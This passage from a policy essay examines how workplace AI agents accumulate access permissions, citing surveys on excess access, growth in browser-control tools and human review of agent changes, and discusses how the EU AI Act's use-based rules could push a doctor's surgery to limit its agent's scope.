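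Agents often inherit excess access. Help Net Security reports that most organisations base an agent's access on preset automation rules or on the permissions of whoever makes the request, and that few base it on the agent's own permissions. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often get more access than they need. If the surgery's agent only booked appointments but used the receptionist's login, it would start with every permission in the first table, without anyone having decided that the extra access was worth the risk.

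The tools that developers connect to agents are also becoming more powerful. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available tools built to a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that let an agent change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads.

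This matters for the accumulation of permissions because a browser can replace several narrow connections. If staff have logged in to the calendar, inbox and patient records, an agent that controls their browser can use all of them. The surgery would save the work of connecting each system but lose most of the limits that separate connections allow. Software and other computing work accounted for about 90% of downloads in Stein's data and office work for about 1%, so the data are better evidence about programmers than about receptionists. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the tool in daily work.

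Some firms seem to be pulling back. In July, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents told VentureBeat that they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review if the changes passed automated checks, or planned to do so within a year. The figure fell to 56% in August, according to *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026). A different mix of respondents could partly explain such a large fall in one month. But dissatisfaction with existing controls is widespread among the 3,600 decision-makers covered in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

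Controls can also be a burden. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,667 executives in which 48% said they had agents acting across workflows, and 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. These delays are a drawback of giving agents broader scope, but an employer who counted only wages and handovers would overlook them.

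### How the law treats narrow and general systems

A law could encourage employers to limit agents by placing fewer requirements on narrow systems. The European Union's AI Act sometimes places more on them, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues blamed in March 2025 on lobbying by companies that make large models. But the Act's strict requirements apply to high-risk AI, and there is a reasonable case for regulating by use, since a narrow tool that judges how urgently patients need care can do more harm than a general assistant that drafts letters.

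Regulating by use is harder when an agent's uses keep changing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the purpose of even a simple system can be ambiguous. If a social media company uses a language model to translate messages, the model's purpose could be social media, translation or predicting the next word. A doctor's surgery could describe its agent's purpose as "answering the telephone", even though some calls require the agent to judge whether chest pain is urgent. A company that sold a tool only for judging urgency would find it much harder to avoid the stricter rules.

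The rules could still give the surgery a reason to limit its agent. If judging urgency counts as high-risk but booking appointments doesn't, the surgery could avoid the extra requirements by making the agent pass every call about symptoms to a person. This would work only if regulators considered what the surgery allows the agent to do, not just what the underlying model can do or how the supplier describes it.
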